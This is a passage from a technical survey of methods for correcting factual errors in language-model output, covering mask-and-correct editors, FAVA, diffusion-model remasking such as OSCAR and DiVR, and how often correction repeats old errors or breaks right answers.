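Choosing the words to mask is then the main difficulty. The most successful method in the experiments was also one of the simplest: mask every word of the claim that does not occur in the evidence. It works well on the Biden claim if the evidence is right:

| Evidence | Masked claim |
| --- | --- |
| Joe Biden graduated from the University of Delaware in 1965. | Joe Biden ___ the University of ___ ___ graduated in 1965 |
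| Beau Biden, a son of Joe Biden, graduated from the University of Pennsylvania. | Joe Biden ___ the University of Pennsylvania ___ graduated ___ ___ |

The passage about Beau protects the false name and removes the correct year.

The corrector's input contains only the evidence and the masked claim, so it cannot make up for a bad mask. For the claim that the film *Ghost* came out in 1994, the masker removed everything except "in 1994", and the corrector could not produce a suitable correction even though the evidence gave 1990. The masker also removed so much of a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign that the corrector wrote about her date of birth instead.

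Human raters judged 200 outputs from each system:

| System | Evidence | Claims corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5 trained on real corrections | chosen by people | 68.9% |
| T5 trained on real corrections | retrieved | 48.9% |
| Mask and correct, best version | retrieved | 40.0% |
| BERT filling the same kind of mask | none | 15.0% |

Thorne and Vlachos took the real corrections from the Wikipedia facts that FEVER's annotators had altered to create false claims. Replacing human-chosen evidence with retrieved evidence lowered the score by 20 points, and training without real corrections lowered it by only another 9. Better retrieval would therefore have helped more than better training data. The paper's introduction gives 24% for the best masking system, which does not match the 40.0% in its results. BERT is an older model that had no further training for this task, so the last row understates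 what a model could do from memory.

The approach does not carry over easily to longer texts. Gao and colleagues gave passages of several sentences to the T5 model trained on real corrections. It fully preserved the intent of only 6% to 40% of them, depending on the dataset, while RARR did so for at least 90%. The T5 model had been trained on single sentences and often cut a passage down to one sentence. In a passage about an Indian pay commission, it kept the year the commission began but dropped its chairman and the date of its report.

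### Mask-to-Correct+

Mask-to-Correct+ needs no training. It prompts a general language model to fill the masks and includes the original claim beside the masked one, so the prompt shows what the claim was about even if the mask covers most of it. The prompt also instructs the model to return the claim unchanged if it is already right.

The masker does not try to judge which words are false. It collects phrases from the claim and picks up to ten that are relevant to it but differ from one another. After picking the set *S*, it gives each remaining phrase *v* the score

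$$\alpha\,\theta(x, v) - (1-\alpha)\max_{s \in S}\theta(v, s),$$

where $\theta$ here measures similarity in meaning, *x* is the claim and $\alpha = 0.3$. Suppose it has already picked "the University of Pennsylvania". If "Pennsylvania" has a similarity of 0.6 to the claim and 0.8 to the phrase already picked, its score is 0.18 − 0.56 = −0.38. If "1965" has similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, its score is 0.09 − 0.07 = 0.02, so the masker picks the year next. Each phrase gives a separate version of the claim with only that phrase masked.

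For every masked version, the language model writes a correction based on the three best passages from one retriever. The original claim joins the list of candidates, and each candidate $x'$ receives the score

$$F(x') = \lambda\,\text{entailment}(x', E) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{ROUGE-L}(x, x').$$

The first term is a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that the evidence *E* supports the candidate. ROUGE-L measures how many words the candidate shares with the original claim in the same order, and is 1 if the two are identical. With $\lambda = 0.5$, both terms count equally. The system repeats the process with four retrievers and takes a majority vote among the four winners.

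Santra and colleagues score the results with SARI, which runs from 0 to 100. It compares the words and short phrases that the system added, kept and deleted with those in a reference correction. These are the scores with Qwen2.5-32B, next to those of the older T5 system:

| Method | FEVER | SciFact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorne and Vlachos, with retrieval | 35.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen without evidence or masks | 43.2 | 35.7 |
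| Qwen with evidence, no masks | 46.9 | 36.3 |
| Masks and the best single retriever | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| Masks and a vote of four retrievers | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Masks and the dataset's own evidence | 51.3 | 42.6 |

Masking with the best single retriever adds 3.4 points on FEVER and 5.4 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Part of this gain may come from choosing among up to ten corrections, since the system without masks writes only one.

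The vote adds very little. On FEVER it gains 0.35 points and takes 37.5 hours instead of 10.2. On SciFact it loses 3.2 points, though that test has only 100 claims. Santra and colleagues tried nine combinations of three to five retrievers on FEVER, and only five combinations beat the best single retriever. The combination they chose scored the same in that comparison as in the main results, so they seem to have chosen it using the test claims. The small gain on FEVER could easily be due to that choice.

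SARI is an awkward measure for this task because it mainly rewards editing. When $\lambda$ is 0, the system leaves every claim unchanged, yet it still scored 21.1 on FEVER's validation claims. At the normal setting, the full system averaged 64.0 on false test claims and 34.1 on true ones, which mostly need no edit. Some reference labels are also wrong. FEVER lists "Great white sharks have never killed people" as true, so the system lost points for correcting it.

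The system's mistakes come from different steps. It rewrote "LinkedIn is based in Spain" to say that LinkedIn is not based in Spain, which is true but omits that it is based in the United States. For a claim that there were 417 Mormons in 2017, one candidate had the reference figure of 15,882,417, but voting selected 64,123.

In another case, the score kept a false claim although the system had written the right correction:

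| Candidate | Entailment | ROUGE-L | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Giver is a TV show. | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| The Giver is a film. | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.882 |

The classifier gave the false claim and the true one almost the same score, so the choice depended on closeness to the original. The correction would have been chosen only with $\lambda$ above 0.91, but raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.8 or 1 lowered the average score. A more accurate entailment classifier would probably help more than reweighting the two terms.

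### Editors trained on inserted errors

An editor can also learn from errors deliberately inserted into true text. The 2023 paper on injecting factual errors trains its corrector this way instead of using masks. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, applied the idea to whole passages. They had ChatGPT rewrite Wikipedia passages in various styles, then had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert about three errors per passage. The roughly 35,000 training examples cost about $3,000.

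The editor FAVA is a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. It reads a draft and five retrieved documents, then flags and corrects errors in a single pass by writing the draft out again with tags around the words to delete and the words to insert. FAVA can also delete a sentence without replacing it, which matters because many errors have no short fix. Among the errors that annotators marked in the answers of three chat models, 48.3% were wrong names, dates or similar details, 18.1% were entirely wrong sentences, and 14.1% concerned things that do not exist.

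Mishra and colleagues tested FAVA on biographies by three models and measured the share of facts that Wikipedia supports:

| Editor | Text by ChatGPT | Text by Alpaca 13B | Text by Alpaca 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT with documents | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 2 13B with documents | 58.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

ChatGPT made its own biographies worse even with the documents in its input, while FAVA improved all three sets of biographies. The score is the share of facts that are supported, so deleting an unsupported fact raises it just as correcting one does. In a separate test on Alpaca 13B's biographies, FAVA raised the score by 1.7 points with one document, 4.5 with five, and 7.6 when the five included the opening of the person's own Wikipedia article.

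Stronger general models have since reduced the advantage of special training. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on FAVA's data and on financial questions with inserted errors. Phi-4 was better than OpenAI's o3 at detecting errors in FAVA's passages, with an F1 of 79.8 against 69.8. But o3, working from instructions alone, was better at correcting them. It raised the passages' factual accuracy score from 34.4 to 92.6, while Phi-4 raised it to 85.1. On the financial texts, one model used as a judge rated the two equal, and two others rated o3 higher.

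o3 did better than Phi-4 at correction, even though the test errors came from the same kind of process as the training errors, which should favour Phi-4. However, the paper describes o3 as another name for GPT-4o, which is a different model, so it is unclear which one Tan and colleagues tested.

### What each system has in its input

| System | Unit it rewrites | Old wording in the input | Length of the new text | Cost |
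| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLARE | one sentence | none of the rejected sentence | free | a search and a second version for 30% to 60% of sentences |
| RARR | the whole passage | all of it | free within the edit limit | one check per question and a full rewrite per disagreement |
| Thorne and Vlachos | one claim | the words left unmasked | free | one rewrite per claim, after training |
| Mask-to-Correct+ | one claim | all of it, beside the masked copy | free, but the score favours small changes | up to 40 rewrites per claim |
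| FAVA | the whole passage | all of it | free | one rewrite per passage, after training |

None of these studies varies only whether the input includes the original wording while keeping the model and evidence the same, so the differences in their results do not show whether including it is better. This would be easy to test with Mask-to-Correct+ by removing the original claim from the prompt and counting how often the false phrase returns.

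### Correction in commercial products

Microsoft released a preview of this kind of editing to its cloud customers in September 2024 and announced it in the blog post *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024). The service compares a model's output with documents the customer supplies, so it does not need to search for evidence. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the output is "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.1", but the document mentions v2.2. The service marks the version number as unsupported and returns the sentence with v2.2.

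According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft promised closer agreement with the source documents, not perfect output. Closer agreement can introduce errors when the documents are out of date. If the customer's file still listed v2.1 after v2.2 came out, the same procedure could replace the correct version number with the old one.

Li and colleagues note that correction was still an optional part of the service in October 2026. According to its documentation, the service supports only English and is available only in certain regions. Li and colleagues also mention a more cautious use of the same idea at the bank BNY, which has several models analyse financial statements independently and passes any disagreement to a person.

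## Why regeneration often repeats the original error

A system can flag the right words, find the right passage and still repeat the false claim. This has three likely causes, and fixing one may not fix the others. The text around the flagged span, which stays fixed, may fit the error better than the truth. The old claim may still be in the model's input, where the model can copy it. Or the model may give more weight to its parametric knowledge than to the evidence.

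### Surrounding text that fits the error

In the Biden draft, the words around the gap would suit almost any university. Suppose the model had instead built on its mistake and written "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia and graduated in 1965." If the system masks only "Pennsylvania", the model has to complete "the University of ___ in Philadelphia", and the most natural completion is the same false answer, "Pennsylvania". A detector is unlikely to flag "Philadelphia", since the University of Pennsylvania is there.

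According to Yao, a visible word makes a diffusion model more likely to predict words that agree with it at other positions. Masking the word removes this influence, but the words it has already influenced remain in the text.

Oh and colleagues measured the effect with the Sudoku puzzles described earlier. Their model writes out its reasoning and then the finished grid. They masked one wrong digit, left everything else in place and had the model predict the digit again. The model gave the old digit an average probability of 0.869 and rarely ranked the right digit above it. When they masked a digit sixteen steps after the model had written it, the average probability of the old digit was 0.962.

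The rise fits the explanation that the model keeps adding text that agrees with the mistake. But the two averages come from different sets of errors, so part of the rise may only reflect which errors were available to test later.

Masking exactly the wrong cells repaired only 6 of the 77 failed puzzles. Oh and colleagues then also masked the reasoning that the model had written since its first mistake, and in some runs reasoning from up to 64 steps before it. The best single setting repaired 13 puzzles. Using the known solution to choose the best setting for each puzzle repaired 15, so 62 stayed wrong even with perfect error detection and the best tested choice of what to mask. The remaining reasoning may have stated the wrong digit outright, so the test doesn't separate the effect of text that repeats the error from that of text that is only consistent with it.

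Remasking works much better when the surrounding text is sound. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) gives the example "He felt very purple." LLaDA2.1-mini, the diffusion model it tests, assigns "purple" a probability of 0.00002, compared with 0.12 for "sad" and 0.11 for "happy". Once the system masks "purple", the model replaces it with a suitable word. Similarly, in 79.9% of the model's errors on CMATH, a set of Chinese school maths problems, the reasoning was correct and only the final answer was wrong. A wrong year in an otherwise accurate paragraph resembles these cases, while a paragraph that describes the wrong person throughout is closer to the failed Sudoku puzzles.

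### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what evidence would have to do to overturn an error that its context supports. If *E* is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid E)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{right})}{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is 10 if the evidence is ten times as probable when the right answer is true as when the wrong one is.

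If the wrong digit has a probability of 0.869, the right digit has at most 0.131, because the other wrong digits share the remainder. The odds in favour of the error are therefore at least about 6.6 to 1. At 0.962, they are at least about 25 to 1. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of at least about 6.6 or 25 just to make the two digits equally probable. To give the right digit a probability of 0.9, the ratio would have to be at least nine times as large, or about 60 and 228 respectively.

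The same arithmetic applies to the example for ARAM, Kim and Ye's method for adjusting how much a diffusion model relies on retrieved passages. In that example, a biography raised the probability of "Delaware" from 0.20 to 0.90, a likelihood ratio of 36. The table below shows the effect an equally strong passage would have if the frozen context favoured "Pennsylvania" as strongly as the Sudoku grids favoured their errors. The last column shows the result with ARAM, using the same settings as before.

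| Odds in favour of the error | "Delaware" without the passage | With the passage | With the passage and ARAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 6.6 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 25 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

At 25 to 1, the passage is barely enough to correct the error, and with ARAM the error returns. ARAM reduces the weight of a passage when the prediction is still uncertain after the model has read it. Here the uncertainty comes from the frozen text, so ARAM would give the passage the least weight where the frozen text most strongly favors the error.

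These numbers are only an illustration, since the Sudoku test used no retrieved evidence. A passage that states the answer outright could have a likelihood ratio far above 36. A language model also might not combine evidence and context according to Bayes' rule.

### Evidence can weaken the influence of nearby words

Good evidence may also change how much the model relies on the surrounding text. Jünger and colleagues, who developed SARDI, measured how strongly neighbouring tokens depend on each other when a model has retrieved passages *D* in its input. Their measure is conditional mutual information:

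$$\text{CMI}(x_i; x_{i+1} \mid D) = \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(x_{i+1} \mid x_i, D)\,\|\,p(x_{i+1} \mid D)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula therefore gives the average change in the model's prediction for a token after revealing the token before it.

Suppose a model assigns 50% probability each to "Albert Einstein" and "Isaac Newton". The first name then determines the surname, and the mutual information between them is 0.69 nats. If a passage raises the probability of Einstein to 99%, the first name adds almost no information about the surname, and the mutual information falls to 0.06 nats.

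The measured values cover nearly the same range. Jünger and colleagues took reference answers to questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and removed the passages needed to answer them one at a time:

| Needed passages in the input | Tokens within names | Other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all | 0.060 | 0.136 |
| one missing | 0.219 | 0.214 |
| two missing | 0.396 | 0.247 |
| none | 0.588 | 0.264 |

When all the passages are present, the model can copy a name from the evidence and hardly relies on the neighbouring word. This suggests that good evidence would also make the model rely less on a frozen context, especially for names, which are a common kind of hallucination.

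This support is indirect, though, because the reference answers contained no errors, so the evidence and the neighbouring words agreed. The test also covered only adjacent tokens, whereas a word such as "Philadelphia" can support an error from further away. The effect also depends on having every needed passage. With just one missing, the dependence within names is more than three times as high. OSCAR retrieves only one passage for each span, and a misleading query can leave it with none of the passages it needs.

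### How many errors survive

Shah and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers OSCAR leaves wrong, but the number can be calculated for LLaDA from their tables. In the table below, "detectable" means that the eight drafts disagreed somewhere.

| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong before correction | 245 | 315 |
| No disagreement between drafts | 38 | 63 |
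| Detectable | 207 | 252 |
| Corrected | 57 | 34 |
| Detectable but still wrong | 150 | 218 |

OSCAR therefore corrected 28% of the detectable wrong answers on TriviaQA and 13% on HotpotQA. Most of the errors it could have caught survived.

These counts come from runs without retrieval. Subtracting the 5 and 1 answers that OSCAR broke leaves net gains of 52 and 33, which equal the reported rises in exact match. The F1 scores in the same table also come from OSCAR without retrieval. Evidence probably corrected some of the remaining errors, but Shah and colleagues don't report how many.

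It also doesn't show how many of the answers still marked wrong repeat the original error. OSCAR may have masked a false name and written the same name again, or replaced it with a different false one. It may have masked other words but not the name. Some answers may be right in substance and fail only because exact match is so strict.

The paper describes the 57 corrected and 5 broken TriviaQA answers as the examples "where OSCAR applies a correction". Since OSCAR remasks about 18.7% of all tokens, these 62 are more likely the answers whose grade changed than the only ones of the 500 whose wording changed. The count therefore probably doesn't show how often OSCAR left an answer alone or refilled it with the same words. Anyone with the outputs could easily count the repeats by comparing the false phrase before and after correction.

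### When the model can read the old claim

A left-to-right editor such as RARR has the whole draft in its prompt, including any false claims. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) compares how a model checks its draft with and without the draft in view. The model writes an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions, and then revises the answer, all without retrieved evidence.

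ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York City. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. In the main experiments, only about 17% of the names Llama 65B listed were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. When writing the list, the model often failed to use facts it could give when asked directly.

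Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways to answer the checking questions. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt that also contains the draft. In the two-step version, it answers them in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt. The last version adds a step that compares each answer with the draft.

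| Version | Wikidata lists, precision | Wikipedia category lists, precision | Short answers, F1 | Biographies, FactScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checking | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint (draft visible) | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step (draft hidden) | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored (draft hidden) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | – | – | – | 71.4 |

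Hiding the draft helped in all four tests. Some of the differences are small, and the two list tests had only 56 and 55 questions. The biographies also became shorter, so a higher share of supported facts need not mean more supported facts. Multiplying the score by the average number of facts per biography gives a rough count:

| Version | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
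| No checking | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with comparison | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft during checking removed almost one more false fact per biography, but also lost about one true fact for every three biographies. The explicit comparison helped more, although the model had to reread the draft to make it. This suggests that the model should not see the old claim while it looks for the answer, but can benefit from seeing it afterwards, when it decides what to change.

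A newer experiment isolates the effect of a visible answer more cleanly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it a second prompt containing an answer and an accuracy rating that they had invented for a fictional model. This prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

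When advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time if the first answer was visible to it and 85.0% of the time if it was hidden. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

Simple copying does not explain this. In a separate test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases but its own answer in only 8.8%. A visible answer therefore seems to influence the model most when the model cannot easily check it, as is usually the case with a doubtful fact.

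When Gemma could not see its first answer, it changed that answer too often. An ideal observer would switch only when the other model's accuracy is higher than its own confidence in its first answer, so advice that is 70% accurate should overturn a first answer with confidence below 0.70. With its answer hidden, Gemma still switched more than half the time at confidences up to about 0.96. On average, its final confidence in the first answer was 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. A system that hides the old claim will repeat fewer errors, but it will also abandon more correct answers.

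Whether the model treats the text as its own also seems to matter. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors appeared in text from someone else. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Forcing the model to continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But" made it much more likely to notice the error, and "Wait" alone reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

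An editor that receives a draft as a document to correct may therefore do better than a model that continues its own answer, even if both have the same text in their input. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) applies this idea by having a model review its text in a fresh session, but it doesn't measure the blind spot directly.

Hiding the draft doesn't always hide the old claim, because the evidence may contain it too. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) tested Llama 2 and two Mistral models on questions they had answered wrongly from memory. When the document with the right answer also contained the model's wrong answer, the model failed to update 1 to 11 percentage points more often. For example, a model that wrongly answered that Joe Biden studied at the University of Pennsylvania might be given a biography that says he studied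 in Delaware and his son Beau studied at the University of Pennsylvania.

### When memory outweighs the evidence

Even when the context is neutral and omits the old claim, the model may write "Pennsylvania" because its weights favour that name. Studies disagree widely on how common this is. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their own answer 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the contradicting passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to explain the disagreement.

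The difference seems to come from the passages. Longpre and colleagues replaced one name with another in an existing text, which can leave the rest of the passage inconsistent with the new name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the contradicting claim throughout. The amount of evidence matters too. In a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, models that received 50 to 100 passages answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time.

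A real biography is fluent and consistent, so the 96% figure is probably the better guide to how a correction system behaves once it has found the right passage. Recent models may even follow passages too readily. *Three Regimes* cites a test by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should have answered from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible contradicting text. Gemma's exaggerated response to advice is consistent with this.

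Memory has more influence when the retrieved passages disagree. In that case, according to *Three Regimes*, models tend to favour the source that matches their memory. Retrieving more passages can therefore also add support for the wrong answer, such as the one about Beau.

The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that evidence is least likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance to evidence better than how well known it was. This is a problem for retrieval, because one of the main reasons to search is that a fact may have changed since training. Biden's university is a fixed fact, so by this measure a passage should be more likely to correct an error about it than to update the name of a country's prime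 minister.

Researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it uses memory or context. Some proposed that certain attention heads, the components that pass information between positions, promote information from the context, while others promote information from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites newer work by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between memory and context changed slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore unlikely to make a model follow evidence reliably.

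With diffusion models, the conflict shows up as disagreement between runs. T, Darshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Tug-of-War*, have LLaDA and Dream answer the same question several times with the same passages, and compute the average difference in meaning between the answers. If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are numerical representations of the answers, the score is

$$\text{TVS} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big).$$

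A high score suggests that the model's memory conflicts with the retrieved evidence. The score needs only two runs, so a correction system could use it to decide which refilled spans need a closer check. It doesn't show whether the memory or the evidence is right, and it would miss a conflict if the model answered from memory every time.

*HealthContradict* (2025), a set of medical questions with contradictory documents, offers a more direct measure. It takes the questions that a model answers wrongly without any document and counts how many it still gets wrong with a correct one:

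$$P_{\text{OR}} = \frac{\text{wrong without a document and wrong with a correct one}}{\text{wrong without a document}}.$$

Applying this to correction would show how often a good passage fails to help. OSCAR's results cannot show that because its counts come from runs without evidence. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that remasking cannot help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, so the right passage alone may fix some of the 368 surviving errors.

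### Refilling in a different order

OSCAR tries to avoid repeats through the order in which the model fills the gap. Shah and colleagues say that the random steps after the first, confident one let the span settle without reproducing the original error. These are the F1 scores for different orders:

| Order | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average with CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 58.2 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
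| All steps by confidence | 56.8 | 43.1 | 61.8 |
| By entropy | 59.4 | 44.7 | 63.2 |
| All steps random | 61.2 | 47.3 | 64.6 |
| Half by confidence, half random | 64.8 | 49.8 | 66.7 |
| One by confidence, then seven random | 68.9 | 52.7 | 69.0 |

Filling the whole span in order of the model's confidence gives a worse result than leaving the text alone, possibly because the frozen context makes the model most confident in words from the old claim. It writes those words first, then fills in the rest of the span to fit them. A random order allows other words to come first.

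But repeated errors alone cannot push the score below 62.9, because F1 stays the same if the model writes the same false answer again. The drop to 61.8 means that refilling by confidence also damaged text that was right or partly right. The table shows that the order matters, but not how much of the improvement comes from fewer repeats.

The size of the effect also calls for caution. On TriviaQA, the best and worst orders differ by 12.1 points, although the model has the same knowledge and no evidence in either case. The best order's scores are identical to OSCAR's main results, so the researchers seem to have compared the orders on the final test questions.

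### BackPlay's rule against repetition

*BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses repeated errors during generation. It adds a small network to an already trained diffusion model and trains the network to estimate whether each generated token is correct. To create training examples, it has the model predict words from a heavily masked text, then inserts those predictions into a more complete version of the same text. The network learns to spot early guesses that later context contradicts.

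At regular intervals, BackPlay masks the few tokens with the lowest scores. Liu and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes predicts the same token again, which then gets another low score and is masked again. This happens when the context has not changed enough to alter the prediction or the score. BackPlay therefore keeps a short list of recently masked positions and does not mask them again for a while.

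The rule bars the position, not the word, so if "Pennsylvania" comes back, it stays in the text until its position drops off the list. With a list of four positions and two masked tokens per round, that takes about two rounds, and other words may have changed by then. This can help while the model is still writing, but it does little for a finished draft, where everything outside the gap is frozen.

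BackPlay's gains are largest when the model writes several tokens at once and makes more mistakes as a result. These are the accuracies on the GSM8K maths problems:

| Tokens written per step | No correction | Random remasking | BackPlay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| 2 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 74.3 |
| 3 | 61.3 | 66.6 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 56.2 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 59.5 |

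At four tokens per step, remasking random words provides more than half of the gain. Many of these errors probably arise because the model generated neighbouring words independently, so a second attempt with more context is enough to fix them. A second attempt would be less likely to correct a false belief about Biden's education. Liu and colleagues also don't test BackPlay without the rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

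A stricter rule would forbid the old word in the gap. The new wording would differ but could still be false, because the model could write "Penn" instead or choose another wrong university. If the detector had flagged a correct name, the rule would force an error.

### Hiding what supports the old claim

The results of Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest another procedure, in which the system asks "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" in a prompt that contains the evidence but not the draft, and then compares the answer with the flagged span. The model would not see "Pennsylvania" until it had to decide whether to change the draft. FLARE already leaves the rejected sentence out of its input, but it does not make this comparison afterwards. Hiding the draft could have a large effect, since in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment contrary advice changed the old answer more than twice as often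 when that answer was hidden.

With a diffusion model, hiding the claim means masking both the claim and the words that support it. OSCAR widens each span by two tokens, which would mask "in Philadelphia" directly after "Pennsylvania" but not a later sentence about the years Biden supposedly spent in that city. A system could search the draft for words that became likely only because of the flagged name and mask those too, but it would then have to rewrite more text.

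### Regenerating a whole block

Oh and colleagues concluded from their Sudoku experiment that a model should rewrite a larger region and not just the wrong tokens. Their method, DiVR, works while the text is still growing:

1. The diffusion model fills a block of 32 tokens.
2. A verifier reads the question and the text so far, and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right.
3. If the score is below 0.5, DiVR masks the whole block and has the model write four alternatives from the same starting point.
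4. It keeps the version with the highest score, which may be the original.
5. The model goes on to the next block. DiVR allows at most three such regenerations per problem.

The verifier uses the diffusion model's own network with a small set of added weights, about 1% of the total. For maths, Oh and colleagues trained it on four answers to each of 2,000 questions, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. Part of the training teaches it to rank answers to the same question. If $z_i$ is its score for a right answer and $z_j$ its score for a wrong one, the training minimises

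$$\log\big(1 + e^{z_j - z_i}\big),$$

which is small when the right answer scores much higher.

On GSM8K, DiVR raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned LLaDA from 68.7% to 78.8%. It corrected 154 of 413 wrong answers and broke 20 right ones. Averaged over five maths and programming tests, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 43.4%, at 1.9 to 3.5 times the usual computation. To find out how much the verifier contributed, the researchers kept the regeneration procedure and changed only the score that controls it:

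| Score that controls regeneration | GSM8K accuracy | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no regeneration) | 68.7 | 1.0× |
| The model's confidence | 72.2 | 2.45× |
| Asking the model whether the text is right | 67.9 | 3.62× |
| Verifier on the model's unchanged internal states | 74.2 | 3.07× |
| DiVR | 78.8 | 2.10× |

Rewriting a whole block is therefore not enough to improve accuracy. When the model judged its own output, accuracy was slightly lower than with no regeneration. Most of the improvement came from the learned verifier.

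The corrections also fit the explanation based on context. Of the 154 corrected answers, 114 diverged from the original in the first block, where the model has only the question as context. A regenerated later block has to continue from the earlier text, including any misreading of the problem. Even so, regenerating a bad start often failed to fix it. In a smaller test on text that the verifier scored below 0.1, one regeneration raised the share of right answers from 13.9% to 26.1%.

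*LOCKR* (2026) returns to an earlier stage of a diffusion model's run instead of rewriting a block. It checks the model's hidden states for signs that the model has settled early on a wrong answer. If the risk is high enough, it goes back, masks part of the answer region and lets the model continue from there. It tries several combinations of stage and amount of masking, and a verifier chooses the best result. Going back removes some of the text that the model wrote to fit the mistake.

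Neither method uses retrieved evidence. DiVR also works during generation, when no text after the block exists yet. To correct a finished draft, it would have to either keep the later text, which may have been written to fit the error, or rewrite all of it. A 32-token block would also cover the whole Biden draft, including the two correct dates. The verifier would need different training too, because maths answers can be marked right or wrong automatically, while checking a biography requires judging whether the evidence supports each claim.

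## New errors introduced by correction, and the checks that catch them

A correction system can turn a true statement into a false one. It may replace a correct claim because it retrieved a passage about something else, it may change words outside the flagged span, or its new words may contradict the surrounding text. A system can also delete true statements, and the shorter text then scores better on many metrics.

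### How often right answers break

Shah and colleagues counted how many of LLaDA's answers OSCAR corrected and how many it broke. Combined with the exact match scores before correction, these counts give the risk to an answer that was already right:

| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong before correction | 245 | 315 |
| Corrected | 57 (23.3%) | 34 (10.8%) |
| Right before correction | 255 | 185 |
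| Broken | 5 (2.0%) | 1 (0.5%) |

Whether correction pays off depends on how good the first answers are. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before correction, *c* the share of wrong answers that the system corrects and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy then changes by

$$c(1-a) - ba,$$

which is zero when $a = c/(c+b)$. With the TriviaQA rates, that is 0.233/0.253, or about 0.92. A model that already answered 92% of the questions correctly would gain nothing from OSCAR, and a better one would lose accuracy.

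This assumes that both rates stay the same for a better model. Five broken answers are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be from 0.6% to 4.5%. DiVR, the method that regenerates whole blocks, broke a similar share of correct answers to maths problems (20 of 906, or 2.2%).

OSCAR's low rate depends on choosing the right spans. When Shah and colleagues refilled random spans, average F1 fell from 62.9 to 62.8, so the damage slightly outweighed the repairs. Correction also lowered the FactScore of RAGTruth answers by 0.030 when there was only one draft, and therefore no disagreement between drafts to show where the errors were.

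Exact match counts a right answer as broken if the system rewords it, so the true number may be lower than five. But the counts come from runs without retrieval, so they leave out any damage from misleading passages. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring corrections and regressions separately, which few of the studies on retrieval do.

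### Passages that override a right answer

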